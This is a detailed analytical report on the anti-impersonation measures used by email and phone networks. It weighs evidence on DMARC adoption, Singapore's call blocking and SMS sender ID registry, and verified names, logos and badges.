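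The share of all 100,000 domains in class 4B rose from 13.1% to 14.8% over the eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly 14 years for half of them to reach 4B. Some domains adopted 3B and then dropped DMARC. The researchers suspect that the owners had seen too much legitimate mail fail, although the scans cannot show their reasons. The study also counts failed DNS lookups as "no DMARC", so some of these domains may not have dropped it.

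The "no protection" label is somewhat too broad. A domain with a policy of "reject" for itself and "none" for its subdomains falls into level 1, even though a receiver that follows the policy would still refuse forgeries of the main domain. The classes also leave out spam filters, which may catch a forgery whatever the policy.

*What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, a newer count by Chenard, found a DMARC record on 58.1% of popular domains in August 2026. Of those records, 64.0% set a policy of quarantine or rejection, compared with 48.8% in the Karlsruhe data. The trend in 2025 was too slow to explain the whole difference, and the stricter Karlsruhe definition probably accounts for some of it. Chenard runs Palisade, an email authentication company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

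Adoption was much higher among domains whose incoming mail went through a large provider, at 89.4% for Microsoft 365 and 80.6% for Google Workspace after adjusting for popularity. Chenard warns that this does not show that the provider caused the higher adoption. Some of the remaining domains may handle no mail, but a fraudster can still forge mail from them.

DMARC is rare among less popular domains. *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a scan of 280.3 million domains that found DMARC records on 15.9 million, or fewer than 6%. The share of records with a policy of "none" fell from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year, mainly because new adopters chose stricter policies. Owners of existing records rarely changed their policies, and 35.8% of those who tightened them had no reporting address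 beforehand. About 29,000 records contained placeholder addresses, such as one at "yourdomain.com", so their owners had probably copied an example without editing it.

None of these counts separates banks or government agencies from other domains, so they do not show how well the organisations that impostors most often imitate have protected themselves.

### What changed in May 2026

In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published three documents that replace the 2015 version of DMARC. RFC 9989, by Herr and Levine, covers the main protocol, RFC 9990 covers summary reports, and RFC 9991 covers reports on individual failed messages. The new version is on the formal standards track, unlike the 2015 version, which was an informational document from outside the IETF's working groups.

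The largest technical change is how a receiver finds the organisational domain, which it uses to decide whether two domains match. Older software consults a list of endings such as .com and .co.uk, under which unrelated organisations can register names. Newer software looks for DMARC records in DNS, starting from the full domain name and working upwards, with at most eight queries. Until everyone has switched, the same message may pass in one and fail in the other. Domain owners can avoid this by requiring identical domains and publishing a record for every domain they use in a From line.

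The new version also drops the percentage setting, because receivers rarely applied values other than 0 and 100 accurately. A test flag replaces it, and level 2 of the Karlsruhe matrix should disappear as receivers update their software. A new setting lets domain owners choose a policy for subdomains that do not exist, so a bank can ask receivers to reject mail from subdomains it never created while it is still configuring the ones it uses.

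The standard also states that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a reject policy. This conflicts with Länge and colleagues, who argue that every domain owner should eventually publish one. The two recommendations agree for a domain that a bank uses only for customer notices. For the domain its employees use for ordinary email, the bank has to weigh protection from impersonation against the risk of losing legitimate mail. Some domains may therefore be outside class 4B for good reason.

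Existing records remain usable because the version label has not changed. Before publication, Länge and colleagues expected little near-term effect for the same reason.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

Large email providers have done more than the standards to make DMARC compulsory. Since 1 February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required SPF or DKIM from anyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts. Senders of more than 5,000 messages a day need both, along with a DMARC record (its policy can be "none") and a From domain that matches the SPF or DKIM domain.

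Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that a sender who reaches about 5,000 messages in one day permanently counts as a bulk sender. Mail without SPF and DKIM, or without a matching domain, may go to spam or be refused. Google began enforcing the rules more firmly in November 2025. The penalty for having no DMARC record is less clear, because one part of the FAQ lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, while another includes an error code for slowing the sender's mail.

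Yahoo's similar rules also took effect in February 2024, but Yahoo does not publish a volume threshold, according to a summary by Egressif. Resend, an email-sending service, says that Yahoo counts forged mail towards a domain's volume. A company could therefore be classed as a bulk sender partly because of mail sent by impostors. Microsoft introduced its rules in May 2025, as Länge and colleagues report. Microsoft also accepts a DMARC policy of none, but recommends reject.

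Because a DMARC policy of "none" is enough to meet the providers' requirements, a domain owner can comply without asking for any protection. Of the 4,069 domains that adopted DMARC during the Karlsruhe study, 31% began in class 1A. The researchers point out that the only advantage of this class is that a record exists, which may satisfy the providers.

The rules may still protect such a domain in another way. A forged message that shows a bulk sender's domain fails the matching requirement, so Gmail can refuse it even if the real owner's policy is none. But the rules cover only mail sent to personal accounts. They don't protect a finance department, a likely target for forged payment requests, if the company uses Google's business email.

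### Effects on forged mail and on fraud

The available figures on results come mostly from Google. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google's 2023 announcement of the bulk-sender rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites figures Google gave to Forbes showing a further 65% fall after the 2024 rules. mundo1phone (2024), a blog that reposted the Forbes article, puts the drop at 265 billion messages in 2024. If both percentages measure the same thing, about 9% of the original volume remains (0.25 × 0.35).

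These changes are large, but they do not show how much forged mail disappeared, because an unauthenticated message is not necessarily forged. When an honest shop sets up SPF for its newsletter, the count of unauthenticated mail falls but the amount of fraud stays the same. The count also falls when a fraudster sets up SPF for their own domain. Google's figures do show that most senders complied, which makes it easier for a filter to treat the remaining unauthenticated mail with suspicion.

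Sendmarc's *Google DMARC requirements* quotes a stronger statement from Roger Grimes of the security-training company KnowBe4, who thinks phishing emails claiming to come from a particular legitimate domain have dropped to "perhaps just a few percent of what they used to be". This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and Sendmarc sells DMARC services.

Losses from business email compromise have hardly changed. APNIC cites an FBI total of $2.9 billion for 2023, the last full year before the bulk-sender rules, and the FBI's figure for 2025 was $3.0 billion. This does not prove the rules failed, since losses might have grown without them. The totals also include losses from taken-over mailboxes, which the rules cannot affect.

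DMARC's effect on total email impersonation depends on three quantities: the share of impersonation that uses exact-domain forgery, the share of those forgeries that DMARC stops, and the share of stopped attempts that impostors do not replace by other means. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of impersonation uses the exact domain, that DMARC stops 90% of it, and that impostors replace half of what they lose with equally successful attempts. The total then falls by 13.5% (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50). If they replace 90%, it falls by only 2.7%. Neither adoption counts nor Google's figures measure any of these quantities.

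### Similar domains, display names and taken-over accounts

Impostors have several alternatives to forging a domain, and DMARC's designers left them out of its scope. The most direct is to register a domain that resembles a bank's. The impostor can then set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for that domain, and the mail will pass every check, because DMARC doesn't check whether the domain is the one the reader expected.

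The From line can also include a display name, which is free text next to the address. A sender can put a bank's name there and use an unrelated address, and many mail apps show the name more prominently than the address. Herr and Levine call false display names an increasingly common form of abuse. Google tells senders not to use misleading display names or put symbols beside a brand name to suggest verification, but fraudsters have little reason to comply. Some providers show a logo beside verified mail to give readers a more reliable sign.

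A hijacked email account at the bank is even harder to deal with, because its mail passes DMARC as the bank's own and benefits from the bank's good reputation with spam filters.

Supporters of DMARC can reply that blocking exact-domain forgery is worthwhile even if every impostor switches to another method. When an email forges bank.example, even a careful reader can't detect the forgery from the address, and nobody can take the domain down because it belongs to the bank. A similar-looking domain is visibly different from the real one. Someone also had to register it, so the bank can search for it, filters can block it and the registrar can suspend it.

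Part of this reply is well supported. A DMARC pass reliably connects a stream of mail to one domain, so a provider can track that domain's sending history. Google warns that it may slow mail from a sender with no history who suddenly sends large volumes. A mass campaign should therefore be harder to run from a newly registered domain than by forging a trusted one.

The argument is weaker for targeted fraud. A fraudster who wants one company to pay one false invoice needs only a few messages, which will not trigger a volume limit, and may have the money before anyone reports the domain. A full test would need data on how long lookalike domains survive and how many people they deceive in that time. The flat losses from business email compromise suggest that impostors who target businesses still have workable methods. If they move to hacked mailboxes, there is no suspicious domain to take down.

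The bank also loses some information from this change. DMARC reports go to the owner of the domain in the From line. Participating receivers can therefore tell the bank when impostors forge its own domain, but when impostors use a similar-looking domain, any reports go to whoever registered it. The bank then has to find the domain by other means, such as watching new registrations or waiting for customers to complain.

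## Blocking forged numbers and registering the names on text messages

Caller ID signing and DMARC both rely on evidence from the sending side, but phone networks can stop some forgeries without it. They can refuse a call from abroad that shows a local landline number before the phone rings. They can also deliver a text under a bank's name only if it comes from the organisation that registered that name.

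Singapore introduced one of these controls in December 2022 and the other in January 2023, and has published figures on each. Forged local numbers on calls from abroad almost disappeared, and scams by text message fell sharply. But total scams rose for two more years, and impersonation of government officials more than doubled in 2025.

### Refusing calls at the border

Calls from abroad enter a country through gateways, where foreign phone companies hand them over. At a gateway in Singapore, the receiving company checks the number each call shows. It can reject a call that shows Singapore's country code, +65, because the call appears local but came from abroad. This check requires no certificates and no help from the foreign company, which may be careless or complicit.

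Blocking these calls is difficult because some are legitimate. A Singaporean on holiday who phones home shows a +65 mobile number, and a bank may use an overseas call centre. The North American Numbering Council, which advises the FCC, describes several European approaches in its 2022 report, *Adoption of Caller ID Authentication Technology and Other Techniques to Combat Robocalls*. Germany requires networks to hide German numbers, except mobile numbers, on incoming international calls, but the calls still go through. Latvia requires networks to block calls from anyone who has no right to use the number shown. Norway has required the same since 2013, where blocking is technically and economically feasible.

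Singapore tightened its rules in stages, according to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's phone companies. The companies began verifying domestic callers in 2017. In 2019 they started blocking commonly forged numbers, such as those of emergency hotlines and government agencies. Since December 2022 they have blocked forged Singapore landline and mobile numbers of every kind on calls from abroad.

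In the first nine months of 2022, callers abroad made around 700 million calls to Singapore that showed a +65 number. In the same months of 2023 they made 18 million, a drop of 97%. The phone companies judged 12 million of these to be forged and blocked them. The other 6 million presumably came from roaming customers and other legitimate callers. If the number of legitimate calls was about the same in 2022, some 99% of the 2022 calls were forged.

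Singapore had no control group, but such a large fall, right after the rule took effect and in exactly the calls it targets, is hard to explain without the rule. The 18 million includes blocked calls, so callers mostly stopped trying, which supports IMDA's view that the rule deters forgery.

It is less clear how many of these callers gave up. Phone companies blocked more than 300 million international calls in the first nine months of 2023, twice as many as a year earlier, and only 12 million of them showed a forged +65 number. The total may have risen because some fraudsters switched to foreign numbers, or because the companies' other filters improved. A foreign number at least makes it harder to pose as a local bank.

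A border check also misses fraudsters abroad who place their calls through a domestic phone company. US investigators traced suspected illegal robocalls between October 2021 and February 2022. NANC reports that almost 56% of the callers were abroad, while almost 60% of the calls originated with US-based providers. At least about 15% of the calls must therefore have come from foreign callers using US providers. The investigators chose which calls to trace, often picking ones that looked fraudulent, so the percentages do not describe robocalls in general.

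### How an organisation registers a name

A sender ID is the name that appears in place of a number at the top of a text. Phones group texts by this name, so a forged message can appear below a bank's real ones. Businesses usually send such texts through aggregators, companies that pass messages in bulk to the phone networks. Without a register, an aggregator has no list showing who may use which name.

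The Singapore Network Information Centre, or SGNIC, runs the country's register. A bank that wants to protect its name goes through these steps:

1. It opens an account with its unique entity number, which Singapore issues to registered organisations, and lists the aggregators it uses. A foreign company must first register a local subsidiary or branch.
2. It applies for a name of up to 11 characters. SGNIC assigns names first come, first served, rejects generic ones, and asks for evidence such as brochures if the name is not unique to the applicant's brand.
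3. After the bank pays, SGNIC adds the name to the list that it sends to participating aggregators every week. The whole process takes about 19 days.
4. When the bank sends a text, the aggregator checks that the sending account belongs to the name's owner or to someone with a letter of authorisation from the owner, such as a marketing firm.

Only aggregators licensed by IMDA may take part, and a text that uses a registered name but comes through any other aggregator is blocked. This limits the number of companies the regulator has to supervise. The register also ties a name to a legal entity, whereas basic caller ID signing covers only a number.

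The sender name on a text has to match the registered name exactly, including capital letters. SGNIC treats "PineApple" and "PineAPPLE" as different names, so a company that mistypes its own name may have its texts blocked or marked as likely scams. An organisation that misses its annual fee payment loses the name and has to apply again, in competition with anyone else who wants it.

The register covers names and certain short codes, but not texts from ordinary mobile numbers, according to IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime*. It also protects only phones with Singapore numbers, so a bank's customers with foreign numbers can still receive forged texts under its name.

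Fraudsters can also take over an organisation's account with an aggregator, and SGNIC warns that this has happened to poorly secured accounts. The resulting texts carry the genuine name and pass the aggregator's check, much as mail from a hacked mailbox passes DMARC. SGNIC advises organisations to require a second login factor for administrators, change access keys regularly and ask the aggregator to cap the number of messages per day.

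### Labels instead of blocking

Since 31 January 2023, a text to a Singapore phone from an unregistered sender name has shown the heading "Likely-SCAM" instead of that name. IMDA intended this as a transition of around six months. SGNIC's *Sender IDs not registered with the SSIR will be blocked* (2023) announced that networks would then block such texts outright.

The blocking did not start on time. iBASIS, which carries texts into Singapore, reported on 31 July 2023, the day before the deadline, that IMDA had just decided to keep the label (*How to Securely Terminate SMS in Singapore*, 2023). SGNIC's guidance for senders still says that unregistered names usually get the label, so the temporary measure appears to have lasted more than three years past its deadline.

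Ireland has had a similar experience. Its regulator, ComReg, opened a register in June 2025, and ComReg's *Unregistered SMS Sender IDs to be modified to “Likely Scam”* set 3 July as the date to start relabelling unregistered names. Blocking was due to follow on 3 October, according to Commsrisk's *“Likely Scam” Warnings Added to Irish SMS Messages with Unregistered Sender IDs*. ComReg deferred it because some aggregators still had technical problems, according to its *Nuisance communications update*. By then more than 12,700 organisations had registered 17,064 names, compared with close to 4,000 registered organisations in Singapore at the end of 2023.

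Australia's sender ID rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *SMS Sender ID changes from 1 July 2026*, a notice from the messaging company 1Stream that relays the regulator's instructions. Texts sent under an unregistered name are labelled "Likely SCAM", and texts that come through an unregistered phone company are not delivered, according to *Likely scam Australia to strictly regulate SMS Sender IDs this year*, which the law firm Mallesons published before the launch. After five months, it is too early to judge the effect on fraud.

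Labelling texts from unregistered names leaves recipients to decide whether to trust them. Clinics, schools and clubs that fail to register get the same "Likely-SCAM" label as fraudsters, and the more legitimate texts people see under that label, the less reason they have to take it seriously. Blocking the texts avoids this problem, but a patient could then miss an appointment because a clinic had not registered.

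### What caused the fall in scam texts

IMDA has reported two large falls in text scams, one before registration became mandatory and one after. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) reports a 64% fall from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. The register had opened only in March 2022, and by October just 198 organisations had joined. IMDA's figures do not show whether those early members were the ones that fraudsters imitated most.

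The last quarter of 2021 also seems to have been an unusually bad one. Texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and around 8% in the second quarter of 2022. Singapore's police counted 23,933 scams in 2021 and 13,576 in the first half of 2022, which gives these rough numbers of text scams:

- all of 2021: 0.10 × 23,933 ≈ 2,400
- second quarter of 2022: 0.08 × (13,576 / 2) ≈ 540
- last quarter of 2021, if 540 is what remained after a 64% fall: 540 / 0.36 = 1,500

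On these figures, the last quarter accounted for more than 60% of the year's text scams, and the other three quarters averaged only about 300 each, fewer than in the second quarter of 2022. The estimate is crude because the percentages are rounded, but much of the 64% may simply reflect the end of an exceptional wave.

The second figure, a 70% fall in the three months after registration became mandatory on 31 January 2023, is better evidence for the register, because by January more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, and every other name then got the scam label. But IMDA does not say which earlier period it used for comparison. Phone companies had also started scanning texts for scams in 2022 and were already blocking known malicious links.

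Part of the gain may not have lasted. If there were still about 540 text scams a quarter in early 2023, as in mid-2022, a 70% fall would have left about 160 a quarter. The police recorded 1,285 in 2024, or about 320 a quarter. The number then fell to 450 in 2025, two years after registration became mandatory, so other measures probably contributed to that drop.

A better test would compare scam texts sent under names with those sent from ordinary mobile numbers, which the register doesn't cover. If the register caused the fall, only the texts sent under names should have decreased, but IMDA's figures combine the two. Regulators could also compare countries, since Singapore, Ireland and Australia introduced nearly the same rule in different years.

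### One sender name for the whole government

A register protects each agency's name, but people still have to know which names are real. Singapore's agencies used to send texts under many different names. Since 1 July 2024, nearly all of them have used "gov.sg", and each text starts with the name of the agency or service. Taiwan's government made a similar change in late 2023, when it began sending all its texts from the code 111, according to Hirdaramani's *Inside Singapore’s plan to tackle SMS fraud with a single sender ID* (2024).

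The aim is to give people one simple rule, but the rule has exceptions. Mothership (2024) reported that the police, the civil defence force and agencies that deal with national service kept their own sender names, such as "POLICE 999". Officials wanted more than one channel available in a crisis and planned to shorten the list of exceptions over time. The police exception is awkward because impostors often pose as police officers.

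Agencies had sent 360 million texts as gov.sg by mid-2026, and no scam text had come from that name, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. This is good evidence that the networks can protect a single name, but it doesn't show whether people now distrust official-looking texts under other names. In the same brief, 84% of the public recognised the gov.sg channel, down from 93% in the force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* six months earlier. The police do not explain the drop, which could come from a change in the survey.

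The register does not protect names on Apple's iMessage or in personal chets in Google Messages, which appear next to ordinary texts and look much like them. By November 2025 the police had seen more than 120 cases in which fraudsters on these services posed as SingPost, the postal company, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

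The police ordered both companies to stop accounts from displaying names that imitate gov.sg or a government agency, or to filter out messages from those accounts. The companies also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders or show them less prominently than the phone number. The first measure covers only government names, so only the second helps a bank or a courier. In the first half of 2026, the police still saw fraudsters posing as couriers on iMessage.

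Governments can apply the same idea to phone calls by reserving a range of numbers. India has set aside numbers beginning with 1600 for calls from banks and other financial firms. Singapore's police plan to test a single prefix for government calls later in 2026, starting with their own officers, and the government is considering a caller name similar to gov.sg. A prefix is useful only if networks stop everyone else from displaying it, so border blocking and checks on domestic callers have to work first.

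### Whether fraud fell or moved

The police figures show that the text controls could do little about fraud as a whole. The table gives reported cases from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* and the two later briefs. The last three rows count scams by how the fraudster first contacted the victim.

| Reported cases | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
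|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Impersonation of officials | 1,504 | 3,363 | 1,772 | 1,363 |
| Text message | 1,285 | 450 | not listed | not listed |
| Phone call | 6,739 | 5,477 | 3,206 | 1,631 |
| Messaging app | 15,145 | 9,355 | 4,731 | 4,636 |

Total scams rose by 47% in 2023, when mandatory registration began, and by another 11% in 2024. They fell by 28% in 2025 and by a further 14% in the first half of 2026. By contrast, cases of impersonation of officials more than doubled in 2025, the first full year of gov.sg, and losses rose from S$151 million to S$243 million. These cases then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026, but there were still almost as many in those six months as in all of 2024.

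The gov.sg name could not have prevented most of these cases, because the fraudsters mainly used phone calls and WhatsApp. About nine in ten cases in 2025 followed the same pattern. A caller claimed to be from a bank or phone company and reported a suspicious transaction. When the victim denied making it, the caller transferred them to a supposed official, who accused them of money laundering and told them to move their savings to a "safety account".

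Some text scammers probably moved to messaging apps, but that can't explain much of the growth in fraud unless they found more victims there than they had by text. Text scams fell by roughly 1,100 between 2021 and 2024, from about 2,400 to 1,285, while total scams rose by 27,568. Even if all 1,100 had moved to apps, they would account for only 4% of the increase.

The police see a shift from phone lines to online platforms, which were the first point of contact in 84% of cases in 2025 and 89% in the first half of 2026. The online share grew mainly because phone scams fell faster than online ones. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, phone-call scams fell by 49%, social-media scams by 24% and messaging-app scams by 2%.

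Fraudsters also seem to be making fewer scam calls. Phone companies blocked over 260 million suspected scam calls in 2025 and about 70 million in the first half of 2026, a little over half the 2025 rate. If better filters had caused the drop in phone scams, the number of blocked calls should have risen.

This drop came more than three years after the border-blocking rule and cannot be credited to it. Over the same period, Singapore made it a crime to misuse SIM cards, required large online platforms to act against scams, introduced caning for scammers and had banks delay risky transactions. By mid-2026, 1.3 million subscribers had also chosen to block all calls from overseas.

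Stronger evidence suggests that fraudsters have moved from forged local numbers to real ones. A fraudster with a Singapore SIM card does not need to forge a number, and the border check does not apply. Police cut off about 9,200 mobile lines in 2023, 57,700 in 2024 and 115,800 in 2025, most of them for scams. Greater police effort explains some of this increase, but the Singapore Police Force also reported in early 2025 that criminal groups were increasingly using local SIM cards, both to receive money and to open WhatsApp and Telegram accounts. Since February 2026, nobody in Singapore may register more than ten SIM cards on monthly contracts. In the first half of 2026, police cut off 19% fewer lines but 13% more WhatsApp accounts than a year earlier.

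## Names, logos and badges shown to the recipient

Singapore's register of sender names lets recipients see the result of a check made inside the network. Marks on calls, emails, messaging apps and social platforms serve a similar purpose, such as a caller's verified name, a logo beside an email or a badge on a profile. The checks behind these marks range from a search of trademark records to a card payment, and recipients rarely know which one an organisation went through. Most experiments have found that people pay little attention to such marks, and even less to their absence.

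### How a caller's name reaches the screen

The oldest way to show a caller's name in the United States is to look it up in a CNAM (calling name) database. The receiving phone company displays the name listed for the caller's number, so a forged number brings up the real owner's name. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for phone companies that compete with the largest carriers, adds that the listings are often outdated or incomplete and that people can manipulate them.

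Branded calling is a newer commercial service that shows a business's name, and often its logo and reason for calling. The business pays a vendor, which checks the business and passes its details to partner phone companies. These services can be costly and are not uniform, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice*.

Rich Call Data (RCD) is an open standard that does the same job by extending caller ID signing:

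1. The bank gives its phone company a name and, if it wishes, other details such as a logo, a website or the reason for the call.
2. The phone company checks these details and signs them, along with the bank's number and the attestation.
3. The customer's phone company checks the signature and sends the details to the phone, unless the caller has asked for privacy.

The signature shows which phone company vouched for the name and that nobody altered it on the way, but not how carefully the company checked it. An A-level attestation doesn't show this either, because the signing standards do not require a provider to verify any name the caller supplies, as the FCC points out in a proposal published in the Federal Register (2025).

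### Who checks the organisation

BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) is an email standard that lets a domain owner publish a logo for mail apps to show beside its messages. For the logo to appear, the message has to pass DMARC, and the domain's DMARC policy has to be quarantine or reject. Gmail also requires a certificate for the logo, and adds a blue tick if the organisation has registered the logo as a trademark. WhatsApp and the social platforms attach a badge to an account instead, and each platform decides who gets one.

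| Mark | Who checks | Evidence required | What the mark means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or logo on a call | The caller's phone company or a branded-calling vendor | No standard list in the US | The company or vendor accepts that the name is the caller's |
| Logo and blue tick in Gmail | A certification authority | Registered trademark, legal registration, control of the domain, applicant's identity | The mail comes from the domain of an organisation entitled to the trademark |
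| Logo without a tick in Gmail | A certification authority | As above, but public use of the logo for a year can replace the trademark | The mail comes from the domain of an organisation that has used the logo |
| Business badge on WhatsApp | Meta, which owns WhatsApp | Business details, with documents such as a registration or tax record where Meta asks for them | Meta has linked the account to that business |
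| Twitter badge before November 2022 | Twitter | Proof of identity, such as an official website or email address, and signs of being well known | The account belongs to the person or organisation it names |
| Twitter badge sold in November 2022 | Nobody | A payment | The account has a subscription |

Names, logos and badges are tied to a caller, a domain or an account, and none shows that a particular request is genuine. In January 2024, someone took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's verified account on X and falsely announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds. The badge was accurate because the account belonged to the agency.

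### Company names in the browser

The longest trial of displaying verified names was in web browsers. A company could buy an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which a certification authority issued after checking the company's legal registration. Browsers then displayed the company's name and country beside the web address.

Google tested whether people relied on the company name that Chrome displayed for sites with extended validation (EV) certificates. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes the field experiment, which was many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study of EV. Chrome showed the name as usual to a control group and hid it from a treatment group. If people used the name to decide whether to trust a site, some of those who no longer saw it should have hesitated before typing a password or card number. Hiding the name did not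 change most of the measures of behaviour.

In September 2019 Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar and into a panel that opens with a click. Firefox made a similar change the next month. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the identity indicators in modern browsers are not effective, and recommended that browser makers consider active warnings about bad sites instead. In their slides, they compare identity indicators to a dashboard light that comes on when the engine is fine, and warnings to one that comes on when it needs checking.

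The experiment is strong evidence that people don't notice when a name is missing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of showing a name, because participants were mostly visiting genuine sites they had other reasons to trust. A name could still reassure someone who was already suspicious.

Smaller laboratory studies had already found similar results. *Look Before You Leap* (2020), a paper on secure displays for virtual reality, summarises two of them. In one, 23% of participants did not look at the address bar or other indicators, and made the wrong choice 40% of the time. The other tested a bank login page that normally showed an image the customer had chosen, as proof that the page was genuine. When the experimenters replaced the image with an upgrade notice, 97% of the 60 participants still entered their passwords.

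A similar image worked much better in a mobile banking app. In *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (2015), 221 people used an app for a fictional bank. Some saw a personal image on the login screen, and a control group did not. Participants did one banking task on each of the first three days, and on the seventh day the app simulated a phishing attack. Everyone in the control group entered their credentials, compared with about half of those who were used to seeing an image.

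This result shows that people can learn to notice a missing mark, but the study's conditions were favourable. Participants had chosen the image themselves and had seen it in the same place at every login that week, yet half of the trained participants still missed the attack. A customer whose bank phones twice a year cannot form the same habit.

### Labels on incoming calls

*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes how Edwards and colleagues tested a label for phone calls, a green "V" with the words "Verified Number" under the caller ID. The label helped people decide to trust a call but not to recognise a scam, so a fraudster with a verified number could benefit from it.

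Sherman and colleagues (2020) tested how people responded to the designs of the ten most popular anti-robocall apps. The most effective warnings made people up to 43% less likely to answer. This effect could disappear when the call showed a number the participant knew, as happens when a customer sees their bank's number.

The 2024 paper's own experiment used spoken warnings. The researchers cold-called 36 blind and 36 sighted people with a simulated scam, preceded by a short warning, a longer one or none. Only two people pressed the key the "scammer" asked for, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Participants said they found the warnings useful, but the experiment can't show whether the warnings protected anyone, because nobody in the group without a warning pressed the key.

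The FCC's October 2025 proposal cites figures mainly from industry surveys, which ask about answering calls. In one survey, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name. Adding a logo raised this to 76%, and adding the reason for the call raised it to 78%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the name. In another survey, 78% said they had missed an important call in the past month because the caller was unidentified.

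Survey answers probably overstate what people do. The Federal Register notice also reports that as many as 88% of calls from businesses go unanswered, and that TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells branded calling, says branding raises answer rates by up to 105%. With that maximum gain, a business that now gets 12% of its calls answered would reach about 25% (0.12 × 2.05), far below 73%.

Neither kind of figure measures protection from fraud. A name that makes people more willing to answer will also do so for an impostor who can get it displayed.

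### When a mark helps the impostor

The sale of badges on Twitter is the best-known case of this harm. For 13 years Twitter had given its blue badge free to accounts it judged authentic and well known. On 9 November 2022 it began selling the same badge for about $8 a month without checking buyers' identities. Within days, people had bought badges for accounts posing as large companies. An account in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion.

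Old and new badges looked the same in the feed, and users had to click a badge to see how the account had obtained it. The change therefore let impostors exploit the trust that users had developed in the badge over years. Many reports blamed the false post for a fall of more than 4% in Lilly's share price the next day, but other insulin makers' shares also fell, so the post's effect is unclear.

Twitter stopped the sale after about two days and resumed it in December, with a review of accounts and a separate gold badge for companies. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that the paid blue badge deceives users about whether X has verified an account.

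A mark can mislead even when the organisation behind it has been properly vetted. In June 2023 a security researcher reported that Gmail had put its blue tick on a message from someone posing as the delivery company UPS. UPS was entitled to its logo, but the impostor's message had passed the email check that the tick relied on. Google responded by requiring a DKIM signature for the tick.

The evidence of misuse is thinner for phone calls. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026) cite examples, submitted to the FCC by ZipDX, of branded calls in which the caller gave a different name from the one on the screen. The same callers used a different number each time and ignored requests to stop. The mismatched names defeat the purpose of verifying a name, but they do not prove fraud, since a call centre may work for several brands.

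Whether a mark does more harm than good depends on how many impostors get it and on how people treat calls without it. Suppose, for illustration, that customers now act on 20 of every 100 impostor calls. After a bank's verified name comes into use, they act on 40 of every 100 that show it falsely and on only 10 of every 100 that don't. If a share *f* of impostor calls shows the name, the number of successful calls per 100 is

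40*f* + 10(1 − *f*)

This is less than 20 if *f* is below one third. But if customers treat unmarked calls as they did before, the second figure stays at 20 and every false mark adds to the harm. It is a serious possibility that customers won't change their behaviour, because people in the browser experiment hardly reacted to a missing name.

### Strict vetting and wide coverage

Supporters of verified names can reply that Twitter's mistake was to sell a badge without checking the buyer, and that marks work when vetting is strict and nearly every genuine organisation has one. The need for wide coverage follows from simple probability. Suppose a bank's customers receive 900 real calls and 100 impostor calls, and strict vetting keeps the mark off 95 of the impostor calls.

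- If 40% of the real calls carry the mark, 540 do not. Of the 635 unmarked calls, 15% are from impostors.
- If 99% of the real calls carry it, only 9 do not. Of the 104 unmarked calls, 91% are from impostors.

Customers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing mark at first, but a great deal once coverage is nearly complete. Company names in browsers never reached that level of coverage. Most websites had no EV certificate, so people had no reason to be alarmed by a site without one. The banking app had complete coverage because the image appeared at every login, and half of its users caught the attack. No scam text had carried Singapore's gov.sg sender name by mid-2026, which also supports the argument on vetting.

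Even strict vetting can fail to prevent confusion between organisations with the same name. In 2017 a security researcher registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained a valid EV certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for its website as for that of the well-known payments company. The certification authority had made no error, because both companies had a legal right to the name. A trademark check gives more protection against this, but many small organisations have no registered trademark.

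The two conditions also conflict. Strict checks are expensive and slow, which discourages clinics, charities and small firms from applying and keeps coverage low. INCOMPAS fears that a few proprietary services will control who can show a name. It points to the registry that US carriers use for business text messages, which it says raised costs for smaller phone companies and did relatively little to stop bad actors. INCOMPAS represents those companies, but the concern applies equally to their customers.

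### The FCC's proposal on caller names

Some phones show a tick or similar symbol when a call has an A, the highest attestation. The FCC thinks people may wrongly take the symbol to mean the call is safe. On 28 October 2025 its three commissioners unanimously approved a proposal to link the A to a name, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. A phone company that sends the symbol to a customer's phone would have to send a verified name with it, but could still choose to send neither.

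The caller's own phone company would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify the name before sending it. The FCC has not decided what would count as reasonable, and asks whether providers should check individuals' names against government identification and how they should confirm that a business may use a brand or logo. It also asks whether a customer's contractual promise to supply accurate information could be enough. Lingo Telecom relied on such a promise when it gave the fake Biden calls an A-level attestation.

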